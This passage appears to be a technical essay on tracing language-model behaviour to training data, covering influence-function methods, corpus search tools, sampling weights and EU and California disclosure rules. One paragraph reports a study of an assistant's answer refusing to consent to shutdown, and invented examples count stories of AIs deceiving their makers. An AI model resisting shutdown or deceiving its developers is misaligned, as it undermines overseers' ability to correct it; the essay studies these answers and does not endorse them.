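| Data value embedding | Yes, by adding up exposures | Yes | Yes |
| MAGIC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How well the methods work on pretraining

MAGIC did not stay accurate over a full pretraining run in the most demanding test. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. They measured accuracy as the rank correlation between the predicted changes in loss and the actual changes after removing data and retraining. Over the smaller model's 30,518 steps, values in the calculation grew until 45% of the scores were no longer finite. Clipping kept the scores finite, but the correlations in two runs were only 0.17 and 0.22, not clearly better than chance.

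The results were different over short stretches of training. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 over four 100-step windows in the larger model's training. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 in one 400-step window, though the batches in the longer windows were also smaller.

The accurate scores applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of individual 512-token blocks barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). Patterns at the level of whole families of data, such as worked examples or code, did reappear. So even a perfect influence score for one web page in one model may be of very little use for predicting that page's influence on the next model trained on the same corpus.

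Studies of much larger models have had to use weaker checks. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored all 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compares compressed and corrected gradients at the final checkpoint. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Retraining the model would have taken too much compute, so they trained the finished model for one more step on each highly ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

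*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates influence from the published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. It also checks whether the patterns hold in models trained with other starting parameters and data orders. Other recent work covers larger models but not their pretraining data. *LoRIF* (2026), for instance, scores only the fine-tuning examples of a 70-billion-parameter model.

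Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, applied TrackStar to Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They grouped the documents by topic and format and averaged the scores in each group. The interactive version, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 576 groups. They checked selected groups by unlearning, which means training a finished model to get worse at certain text, and compared the results with unlearning random text on the same topic. Unlearning takes less compute than retraining, but suppressing something a model has learned may not have the same effect as never teaching it. The averages describe a typical document in each group, while a group's total effect would also depend on how many times its documents appeared in training.

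Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did retrain, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical feature, or that supported a certain fact, and trained a second model without those sentences. For the test questions that only the full model got right, they then checked whether influence methods would pick out the missing sentences. The share of target sentences among the ten highest-ranked varied widely:

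| What they removed | Best share in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Sentences like "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Certain questions beginning with "which" and similar words | 51% |
| Negative expressions such as "not … anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" | 30% |
| Sentences supporting facts | 35% |

These figures are for the largest models. The test was also favourable, because the ranking used the difference between a correct sentence and an incorrect version of it, and someone investigating an ordinary output would not have the incorrect version. For negative expressions and reflexive pronouns, the correct sentence alone was not enough. K-FAC, which is closely related to EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues did not vary when the target sentences appeared in training or how many there were, so the study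 doesn't test whether the methods respond correctly to either.

### One hundred copies

Accurate influence scores for single documents can still mislead about a group of documents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model trained on k copies of a text scores 1 − e^(−k/10) on some question. The first few copies raise the score a lot, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. Any curve that levels off would behave the same way.

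| Change to the training data | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove one of 100 copies | −0.000005 |
| The same effect multiplied by 100 | −0.0005 |
| Remove all 100 copies | −1.0 |
| Add one copy where there was none | +0.095 |
| The same effect multiplied by 100 | +9.5 |

Adding up the effects of removing each copy alone understates the group's influence by a factor of about 2,000, while counting every copy as if it were the first overstates it by a factor of more than nine. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) warns of the overestimate, because two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though adding both has about the same effect as adding one. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes the underestimate, which occurs because leaving out one example removes only the information it doesn't share with others. Both are right, because the first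 measures from a corpus without the duplicates and the second from a corpus that contains them.

A model may therefore have learned a text even if the text's individual score is low. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured how much including each record in the training data improved the model's predictions of that record. The average was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. Yet the records with near-duplicates could be easier to extract from the model. Removing one of them made less difference because similar copies remained, and those copies helped the model memorise what they had in common. Translations and retellings might have the same effect in a model capable enough to treat them as duplicates.

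Methods that follow the training path score copies of the same document unevenly, since later copies reduce the value of earlier ones. If a page appears seven times, the last copy may get a much higher score than the first. These scores correctly describe the effect of removing a single copy, but the first copy's low score is a poor guide to the effect of removing all seven.

In their arithmetic experiment, Lee and colleagues found that removing all the worked examples had a much larger effect than the examples' average score suggested. The average was close to zero because some examples had strongly helpful scores and others strongly harmful ones. When they continued training without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. The mismatch between the scores and this result is partly due to duration,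 since the scores covered 100 steps and the deletion lasted eight epochs. The test problems also used the same format as the worked examples, so some of the loss may have been in handling the format.

A group's influence is only well defined once the experimenter has specified what replaces it, because something has to fill the space when the group is removed. When Lee and colleagues removed web text from the same run, the model solved 15 more problems than after a random removal, but arithmetic had also risen from 50% to 57% of the data. The gain may have come from the extra arithmetic rather than the missing web pages.

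### Do matching words identify influential documents?

Someone who wants to know where a model learned a fact would naturally look for documents that state it. Chang and colleagues compared this approach with their own on 5,415 facts. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and Gecko ranks them by similarity of meaning:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step |
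|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that stated the fact were often not the ones that changed the model most. Many of the passages TrackStar selected mentioned only one of the two names involved, or supported a general expectation, such as which nationality usually goes with a surname. With larger models and longer training, more of the selected passages stated the fact.

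However, the one-step test favours TrackStar. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the answer's gradient. Because a training step follows the gradient, the test measures something close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures the effect of one more exposure on a finished model. If the model learned a fact from a page early in training, another exposure to that page may have little effect, and the page would score poorly even if the model could never have learned the fact without it.

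Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining experiment provides better evidence. Their model, trained on Wikipedia, gave correct answers for about 660 of the facts for which the corpus had at least ten sentences naming both entities. They removed all such sentences they could find for those facts, along with sentences naming only one of the entities if it was fairly rare. The retrained model got 261 of the facts wrong, or about 40%. It evidently relied on other text for the rest, such as sentences with other forms of the names, or related facts that made the right answer easy to guess. Counting only the sentences that name both entities would have overestimated how much the model depended on them.

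In the same study, word matching with BM25 was far better than any of the influence methods at finding sentences with reflexive pronouns. It made no errors in its top ten results, because the pronoun itself identifies these sentences. BM25 did as well as the best influence method on questions beginning with "which" and similar words, but worse than the best one on the other two grammatical features and on facts.

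Outputs that depend on a method or an attitude are harder to trace by their wording. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) scored the influence of 5 million documents on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. In three of four comparisons, a document that influenced the solution to one mathematical problem tended to influence the solution to another of the same type, even though the answers differed. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers.

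Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In their 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were about bishops or coalition politics. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal asks its crew to stay, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A search for the assistant's words would have missed both. The order of phrases still mattered, and influence fell to almost nothing when a passage mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the question and answer.

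Gradient methods can give a document a high score because it is laid out like the answer, rather than because of its meaning. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared gradients for tests with seven answer formats, in eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. Gradients were similar when the answers had the same structure, even across different tasks, and nearly unrelated when the same task required a different structure. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting text also makes gradient methods less accurate. These methods usually average the score over a document's tokens, so one relevant sentence in a long page may hardly affect the result.

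## What corpus search tools count and when the counts mislead

Influence methods need a great deal of computing power, so most people who want to connect a model's behaviour to its corpus use a search tool instead. A search takes seconds and returns the number of matches in the files the tool has indexed. Those files may be a raw web crawl, a document pool, a training mix or some combination.

### What the tools index

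The ROOTS Search Tool (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) searches a 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus that the BigScience research collaboration assembled to train its model BLOOM. It offers two kinds of search. A fuzzy search ranks snippets of up to 128 words by relevance to the query. An exact search finds every occurrence of a phrase, gives the total and lists the matches in random order. Each result names its source and gives a document number, but doesn't show how often or when training drew on that source. The indexed text also differs slightly from the training text. BigScience ran a script to remove personal information from one large web source before training, but the index contains the original text. A match on an email address therefore doesn't show that BLOOM trained on that address.

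Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) built *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD), a tool that searches and counts text in ten released corpora. They list the models associated with each corpus and warn that, for six of the ten, the model did not train on exactly the version they indexed. The Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models, is not one of those six. Its makers repeated some sources on purpose and stored the repeats in the files. Of its 211 million documents, 139 million have at least one exact copy. These form 64.6 million groups of identical documents, so about 74 million documents, or 35%, are surplus copies. A count in the Pile includes the deliberate repeats, so it is a better guide to what Pythia trained on than to how common a text was on the web.

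Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) is a faster engine that counts phrases of any length. It uses a suffix array, the sorted list also used for substring deduplication. To count a phrase, the program finds its first and last entries in the list and subtracts one position from the other. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The result includes every occurrence, whereas a document count would include a novel only once, however often it contains the phrase.

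Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* mostly lists indexes of released corpora. Its Pile index has 210,607,728 documents, the same number Elazar and colleagues counted, so it evidently includes the stored repeats. But if developers store each document once and repeat it only during training, no index of the files can count the repeats. For each match, a query returns the text, the document's length and its number in the corpus, but no training stage or step.

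OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's response instead of a search phrase. It finds the longest passages of the response that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. If a passage occurs more than ten times, OLMoTrace picks ten occurrences at random, so a phrase with 11 matches can look the same on the screen as one with 11 million.

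OLMoTrace's index is unusually complete. It covers 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, midtraining and post-training data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. However, it leaves out midtraining sources that were already in the pretraining data, so a document used in both stages appears only as pretraining data.

| Tool | What it indexes | Counts upsampled copies? | Shows stage or position? |
|---|---|---|---|
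| ROOTS Search Tool | The whole corpus assembled for BLOOM | Only copies stored in the corpus | No, only the source |
| WIMBD | Ten released corpora | Only copies stored in the corpus, as in the Pile | No |
| infini-gram | Released corpora, and data from all stages for some OLMo models | Only copies stored in the corpus, as in the Pile | No |
| OLMoTrace | One model's data from all stages, minus repeated midtraining sources | Gives no counts | Shows the source document, but no position in training |

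Comparing two infini-gram indexes can sometimes show which training stage a match comes from. One index covers OLMo 2's pretraining mix, and the other covers the 32-billion-parameter model's data from all stages, with 82 million more documents and 35 billion more tokens. If a phrase has more matches in the second index, the extra ones come from midtraining or post-training. Equal counts don't rule out a repeat in a later stage, because the second index has the same gap as OLMoTrace.

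Olmo 3's training data is harder to search than its predecessor's. OLMoTrace works with Olmo 3, and Willison has tried it on the 32-billion-parameter version. But infini-gram's list of indexes doesn't include one for Olmo 3, so *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) gives no phrase frequencies for these models. Researchers who want counts can download the training mix and index it themselves with infini-gram's software.

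Some newer indexes don't correspond to any model's training data. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, describes infini-gram mini, which needs about a twelfth of infini-gram's storage and covers 83 terabytes of text, including the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. Counts vary between indexes, so a figure for how often a phrase occurs "in the training data" means little without the name of the index. In an example query in infini-gram's documentation, "University of Washington" has 2.35 million matches in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data for Meta's first LLaMA model. The examples in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* give 3.20 million matches for the same phrase in an index of DCLM and 0.89 million in a single Common Crawl snapshot.

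### Two texts and four places to search

In an invented example, text A is a clear explanation of tides on a single web page. The developers rate it highly, put seven copies in the pretraining mix and use it once more in midtraining. Text B is an advertisement that appears on 1,000 pages. Deduplication reduces it to one copy, which the developers then leave out of the mix because its quality score is low.

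| Where someone searches | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 1 | 1,000 |
| Pool after deduplication | 1 | 1 |
| Pretraining mix | 7 | 0 |
| Training stream, both stages | 8 | 0 |

A search of the raw crawl makes the advertisement look a thousand times as important as the explanation, although the model never trained on the advertisement. A search of the pool gives the two equal counts. Only a search of the mix shows that the advertisement is missing, and even that search doesn't count the explanation's appearance in midtraining.

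Even the correct count of 8 exposures doesn't give Text A's effective weight, because exposures in different training stages have different weights. By the rough estimate given earlier for Olmo 3, a midtraining exposure has 2 to 16 times the weight of an average pretraining exposure, so Text A would have the weight of 9 to 23 pretraining exposures.

Deduplication causes most of the difference in this example, and searching a deduplicated pool avoids it, but sampling can still make the count misleading. Olmo 3 uses at most about seven copies of a web page, so a pool count can understate the page's exposures in pretraining by a factor of about seven at most, but it can overstate them without limit because the true number may be zero.

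### Why plain counts often work

Despite these problems, plain counts have a good record of predicting what models know. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that named both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when about ten documents named both, and more than 55% right when about 10,000 did.

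Kandpal and colleagues describe no correction for how often training sampled each document. For GPT-3, whose corpus is private, they scaled up counts from a different corpus. Their counts are also rough because many matching documents don't answer the question. When they read a sample of 300, only 33% contained enough information to do so, and another 27% were partly relevant. The pattern was still visible because the counts ranged from ten to more than 100,000, which makes an error by a factor of three relatively small.

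Two checks suggest that the link between document counts and accuracy isn't just a result of common facts being easier. People who answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, where the models did worst. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that had had many matching documents. Both training runs made a single pass over a corpus without exact duplicates, so document counts and exposure counts were nearly the same. The experiment is good evidence that exposure matters, but it can't show that a document count is an adequate substitute for an exposure count when the two differ.

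More recent work has counted exposures directly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, reconstructed the training batches of two early OLMo models and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms. They wanted to know when a model represents a relation linearly. For the relation between a country and its capital, this means that one linear formula converts the model's internal representation of "France" into that of "Paris", and the same formula works for other countries.

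How well the formula worked correlated (0.82) with how often, on average, the paired names appeared in the same training sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula worked almost perfectly for relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average. In the billion-parameter model, the threshold was about 4,000. It made no difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training.

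Merullo and colleagues also compared their batch counts with plain counts from WIMBD, the most direct test of the shortcut. The correlation was 0.99, though the plain counts were slightly too high because two names can appear in the same document but fall into different training sequences. This was a fairly easy test because both counts came from Dolma, the corpus prepared for these models. The result supports using plain counts of a training corpus, but it doesn't show how well they would work on a much larger pool that the developers had yet to filter and reweight.

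Other studies avoid the problem in similar ways:

- *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* counts how often each country or person had appeared by the time of each checkpoint. Early in training, a model that has to say which of two countries is larger tends to pick the one it has encountered more often. This habit weakened when the researchers evened out the countries' frequencies in the training text, so frequency was at least partly its cause.
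- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts individual tokens in the exact shuffled copy of the Pile that the Pythia models trained on.
- Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how well 38 models could recall scholarly references. In 16 of these models, size and the topic's representation in the training data together explained 60% of the variation. Within individual model families they explained 74% to 94%.

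These relationships are too loose for small errors in a count to matter. Merullo and colleagues used theirs in reverse, estimating how often a term appeared in a model's corpus from the model's internal representations. For GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, 65% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but they estimated 5,826 from the representation of her as Prince William's mother and 131 from the representation of her as Prince Harry's.

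Even counts corrected for sampling don't always predict what a model learns. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model could name the constellation of a given star 84% of the time, although the star and constellation names appeared together only about 21 times on average. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for studying how models acquire knowledge, finds that the frequency of a fact doesn't fully determine whether a model learns or forgets it, and suggests that when the fact appears in training may matter too.

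### When sampling changes the ranking

Suppose that a search of the pool finds C occurrences of a text, and that the documents containing them appear r times on average in the training stream. Then, ignoring documents that training used only in part,

exposures = C × r

Plain counts rank texts well if C varies much more than r and the two are unrelated. Let σ_C and σ_r be the standard deviations of their logarithms. The correlation between plain counts and exposures, also on a logarithmic scale, is then

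σ_C / √(σ_C² + σ_r²)

If the sampling rate r typically varies by a factor of two, this gives:

| Typical variation in plain counts | Correlation with exposures |
|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 0.96 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.71 |
| Factor of 1.25 | 0.31 |

Country names are like the first row. In OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times, a ratio of 65 to 1. If these were pool counts and Olmo 3's average sampling rates applied, the worst case for the ranking would be that "China" appeared only on ordinary web pages, with 0.55 copies each, and "Luxembourg" only on mathematical pages, with 4.5. "China" would then have about 243 million exposures and "Luxembourg" 31 million, so the ratio would be about 8 to 1 instead of 65 to 1, but "China" would still rank higher.

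The formula no longer applies when the sampling rate depends on a document's topic or style. Suppose a pool contains 3,000 stories in which an AI deceives its makers and 1,000 in which it is honest with them. If the deception stories are mostly scrappy forum posts and average 0.1 copies each in training, while the honesty stories are mostly polished essays and average 3, the model trains on 300 copies of deception stories and 3,000 of honesty stories, although a plain count of the pool shows three times as many deception stories.

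Counting thousands of documents would average out random differences in sampling, but not a consistent difference between forum posts and essays. Consistent differences are likely because developers set sampling rates by topic, source and quality, which are also what people usually want to compare. Given what Olmo 3's quality classifier favours, a pool count would probably understate the weight of explanatory writing about AI and overstate that of rambling arguments about it.

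Assuming that all documents were sampled at the same rate can be misleading when the counts are close. If a search finds 1,200 documents for one side of a political question and 1,000 for the other, the difference is far smaller than the variation in sampling rates, so it isn't enough to conclude which side the model encountered more often.

### Sentences are harder to count than subjects

People often search whichever corpus is available and assume that the model's training corpus is similar. This is reasonable for broad subjects, because a fact that is common in one collection of English text is usually common in others. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across the corpora.

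The assumption fails for particular sentences. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count 747 sentences from the middle of six classic novels in both the Pile and OLMo 2's pretraining mix. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo mix and ten times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in the OLMo mix and fourteen times in the Pile. These counts cover a much narrower range than those for the trivia questions, which makes a low correlation more likely. But most of the differences are between whole books, so they probably reflect which sources each corpus included and how often it repeated them.

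Even in the right corpus, such counts said little about how a model treated a sentence. Nik Khah tested whether the billion-parameter OLMo 2 model predicted sentences from its training data better than altered versions with one word changed, along with some other sentences that the index didn't contain. An AUC score of 0.5 means that the model's loss can't distinguish the two groups, and 1.0 means that it separates them perfectly:

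| Copies of the sentence in the pretraining mix | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 0.83 |

The scores don't rise with the number of copies until the famous lines, and there were only twelve of those. In a second test, Nik Khah ran the same sentences through OLMo 2 and Pythia models of similar size. The model family trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it only very slightly better, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between the difference in copies and the difference in loss.

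This can be reconciled with the Hubble experiments, in which four copies of a passage had a measurable effect. Relative to the length of the run, four copies in Hubble's 100 billion tokens correspond to about 180 in OLMo 2's 4.6-trillion-token mix, and most of the sentences from novels had far fewer. Hubble's passages were also longer, so there was more to memorise and detect.

Errors in the counts might explain some of the weak relationship between copies and loss, but probably not most of it. The Pile stores its upsampled copies, so the Pythia counts should be close to the number of exposures. Yet within each book, the correlation was no stronger for Pythia than for OLMo 2. The more likely explanation is that a few dozen copies of one sentence have very little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens.

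### A count of zero

A search for an exact phrase misses any copy with a different quotation mark or line break, so Nik Khah treats the counts as a minimum. In one test, lengthening the search phrase from 6 to 40 words left most counts unchanged, but a few fell by a factor of ten or more after about 25 words. A 140-word paragraph typically had no matches, even though it came from a novel with many copies in the corpus, so someone who searches for a full paragraph could wrongly conclude that the book is missing. Nik Khah instead searched for sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to be distinctive but short enough to match despite differences in formatting.

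Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" finds the word but not the letter inside other words. It can also search for two terms near each other, by default within 100 tokens. If either term is very common, the program examines only a random sample of the documents. According to its documentation, a search for "birds" and "oil" together may therefore return zero. An offline index can also look like an index without matches, so Nik Khah began every batch of searches with the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded the batch if that returned nothing.

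### Which questions need weights

A plain count is most reliable for checking whether a text is present. Piktus and colleagues found 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth in ROOTS, all about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. BLOOM therefore could not have learned from this corpus that Elizabeth II had died in 2022. Changing the sampling weights would not have helped, because they only affect how often the model sees text that is already in the corpus.

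Finding a text is less conclusive if the index covers the pool from which the training mix was drawn. If each page had an independent one-in-three chance of reaching the mix, roughly the upper limit for Olmo 3's web pages, a passage found on ten pages would have a 98% chance of appearing in the mix at least once. But the chances aren't independent if all ten are low-quality pages of the same kind, because the developers may well have dropped them all.

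A corpus search can find leaked test questions, but it can't establish how much the leak raised a model's score. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for documents containing all the input text of a question from any of 82 tests. They found little or nothing for 67 of the tests, but for eight tests, more than half the questions were in RedPajama. Such a result is a good reason to distrust the score of a model trained on that corpus. Estimating the leak's effect would require knowing at least how many times the questions appeared and at what stage of training, since models memorize text most strongly when it appears late.

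Liu used infini-gram mini to show that many important tests have leaked heavily into web-scale text. A test that appears in a 2025 web crawl is a risk for any model trained on that crawl, but a particular developer may have removed it before training. A match can also come from text that is common outside the test. When an OLMo model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the post-training data. That step occurs in many combinatorics exercises, so the match isn't evidence that the model had trained on the problem.

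An approximate count is usually enough to judge what a model is likely to know, provided the differences between counts are large. Piktus and colleagues found at least 47 sources in ROOTS for Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech and at least 7 for a lesser-known passage from *Macbeth*. BLOOM completed the first correctly but not the second. A comparison between 47 sources and 35 would not have been informative.

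Estimating how common an attitude is in the training data requires knowing how heavily each source was weighted, because attitudes are unevenly spread across sources. Piktus and colleagues searched ROOTS for "Two Muslims" after finding that BLOOM sometimes mentioned guns or death when continuing a sentence that contained those words. Many of the matches in web text mentioned violence or terrorism, while those in Wikipedia and scientific papers were more varied. How often the association appeared during training therefore depends on the weight of each source.

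As an invented example, suppose that a phrase occurs 1,000 times in web pages, half of them hostile, and 200 times in Wikipedia, a tenth of them hostile. The share of hostile uses then depends on the sampling rates, here taken from the figures for GPT-3 and Olmo 3 given earlier:

| Sampling | Copies of each web page | Copies of each Wikipedia page | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 | 1 | 43% |
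| Olmo 3's average rates | 0.55 | 0.68 | 42% |
| GPT-3's average rates | 0.44 | 3.4 | 26% |

With Olmo 3's average sampling rates, the plain count is almost exactly right, because the rates for the two sources are similar. With GPT-3's rates, it overstates the hostile share by two-thirds. Even the Olmo 3 figure would be wrong if the hostile pages had lower quality scores than the rest, because the rates are averages over high- and low-quality pages.

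Attitudes are also hard to search for. The matches for the start of the sentence about two Muslims included research papers about bias in language models, which quote the phrase to criticise it. Matlin and Chakraborty estimated which documents influenced Olmo 3's answers about social situations, and the most important categories included literature and customer support, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Someone counting documents about empathy or social skills would have missed most of the influential ones, even with the right weights.

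## Records and disclosures that would reveal training weights

A search tool could report exposures instead of matches if it had the record of the training run. A developer that keeps its training settings and logs already has almost all of this information, because the training program needs it to run.

| Record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Files in the training mix | Which documents were available, including stored repeats |
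| Sampling ratios and repeat limits | The average exposure count for each source |
| Tokeniser, sequence length and batch size | Where each sequence begins and ends, and how many share a step |
| Random seed and shuffling code | The step at which each sequence appears |
| Loss masks | Which tokens gave the model no direct training |
| Learning-rate schedule and weight decay | How much each step counts |
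| Log of restarts and skipped batches | Which planned steps never reached the final model |
| List of averaged checkpoints | Whether a document affected all of them or only some |

Most of these are ordinary settings in OLMo-core. Besides the ratios and repeat limits described earlier, a developer sets a seed and the number of tokens per step, and can supply files that mark which tokens to leave out of the loss. A developer can also attach a label to each data file, and by default OLMo-core passes that label along with every sequence from the file.

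Restarts are easy to overlook. Suppose the loss jumps at step 10,400, and the developers return to the checkpoint from step 10,000 and skip the 400 batches that followed it. The log of the first attempt shows the model training on those batches, but they have no effect on the final model. Every later batch also comes 400 steps earlier than it would in the order generated from the seed alone.

### Joining a search index to the record

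A search index gives the location of each match in the corpus files. For each sequence, the training record would need to list the source file, the range of tokens, and the step that used it. A program could then find every sequence that overlaps a match and return the stage and step. It should compare ranges of tokens instead of whole documents, because one document can span two sequences that the model trains on at different times.

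The extra storage is small. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 672 million sequences in pretraining. At 16 bytes per sequence, the record would take up about 11 gigabytes, compared with 22 terabytes for the tokens at four bytes each.

For the invented explanation of tides in the previous section, a search might return this:

| Stage | Exposures | Masked | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 | 1 | 41,200 to 633,800 |
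| Midtraining | 1 | 0 | 7,300 |

Here the filter for repeated tokens masked one copy, so only seven exposures trained the model. If the tool had the learning-rate schedule, it could also add up the weights of those steps. For a search that matches thousands of stories about AI, it could return totals for each training stage, which would show whether the model had trained more on stories about deceptive machines or honest ones. Reinforcement learning would need a separate log of the model's own output.

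### What open developers release

Outsiders can already recover the stream for some models. Researchers have worked from the exact shuffled copy of the Pile that the Pythia models trained on, and Merullo and colleagues rebuilt the batches of two early OLMo models. For the SwaFlow models of 2026, anyone can compute the order from a seed.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 has published most of the necessary parts. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.mixes* lists a manifest for each stage of next-token training. Each line of a manifest contains a label and the path to a token file. Two of the midtraining manifests are named "ingredient1" and "ingredient2", and presumably belong to the larger model's two parallel runs. An outsider with these files, the settings and the right version of the code should be able to recompute most of the training order, but would still need to know about any restarts.

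The mixes that Ai2 offers for download are reconstructions, so a search index meant to return exposures should use the files in the manifests instead. The code lists manifests for both "OLMo-mix-0925" and "OLMo-mix-0925-official", and a comment indicates that training used the official version.

If the developer has published checkpoints and the loss at each step, researchers can check a reconstructed stream by running a checkpoint on the batch that should come next and comparing the loss with the published figure. A wrong batch would usually give a slightly different loss.

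### What the law requires

Developers of closed models face two main disclosure rules, and neither requires them to publish training weights. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary and states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources.

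For text, developers choose one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus three thousand times smaller. The range also describes the data before training starts, so it needn't reflect any repetition during training.

Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text, that they used. Olmo 3's mathematical web pages make up about 0.4% of its pool. If they counted as a separate dataset, the developer would only have to describe them in general terms, even though each page appears 4.5 times on average in the pretraining mix.

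California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, lists twelve topics that developers must cover on their websites. These include the number of data points in the datasets, which can be given as a range, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data. A developer could answer that it had removed duplicates and favoured good pages without saying how many copies of any document remained.

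AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the dates on which they first used their datasets, which is the closest it comes to requiring information about training order. A late date might suggest that a dataset was used in midtraining. But "first used during the development" of a system could also refer to a small trial, like the microanneals that Ai2 ran before choosing its midtraining mix.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure produced under these rules, is dated September 2, the day before the model's release in the EU.

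| Information | EU template | AB 2013 | OpenAI's EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and the largest scraped websites; descriptions of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets | Common Crawl by name, the rest by type |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | Number of data points, in ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Mixture ratios | Not required | Not required | None |
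| Repetition | Not required | Not required | None |
| Timing | Dates of collection | Dates of collection and first use | Dates of collection |
| Learning rate and loss masks | Not required | Not required | None |

The template calls for large developers to list the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of content, but OpenAI's summary instead gives types of site, such as "legal and government resources". OpenAI names three of its own models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources of synthetic data, but doesn't disclose how much of the training text they generated.

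Other disclosures are no more detailed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems together and gives the size of their datasets as "trillions of tokens". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first filing as similarly general.

#### Status in late 2026

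The EU obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, and none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated July 29, 2026, four days before the Commission's AI Office was due to begin enforcement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

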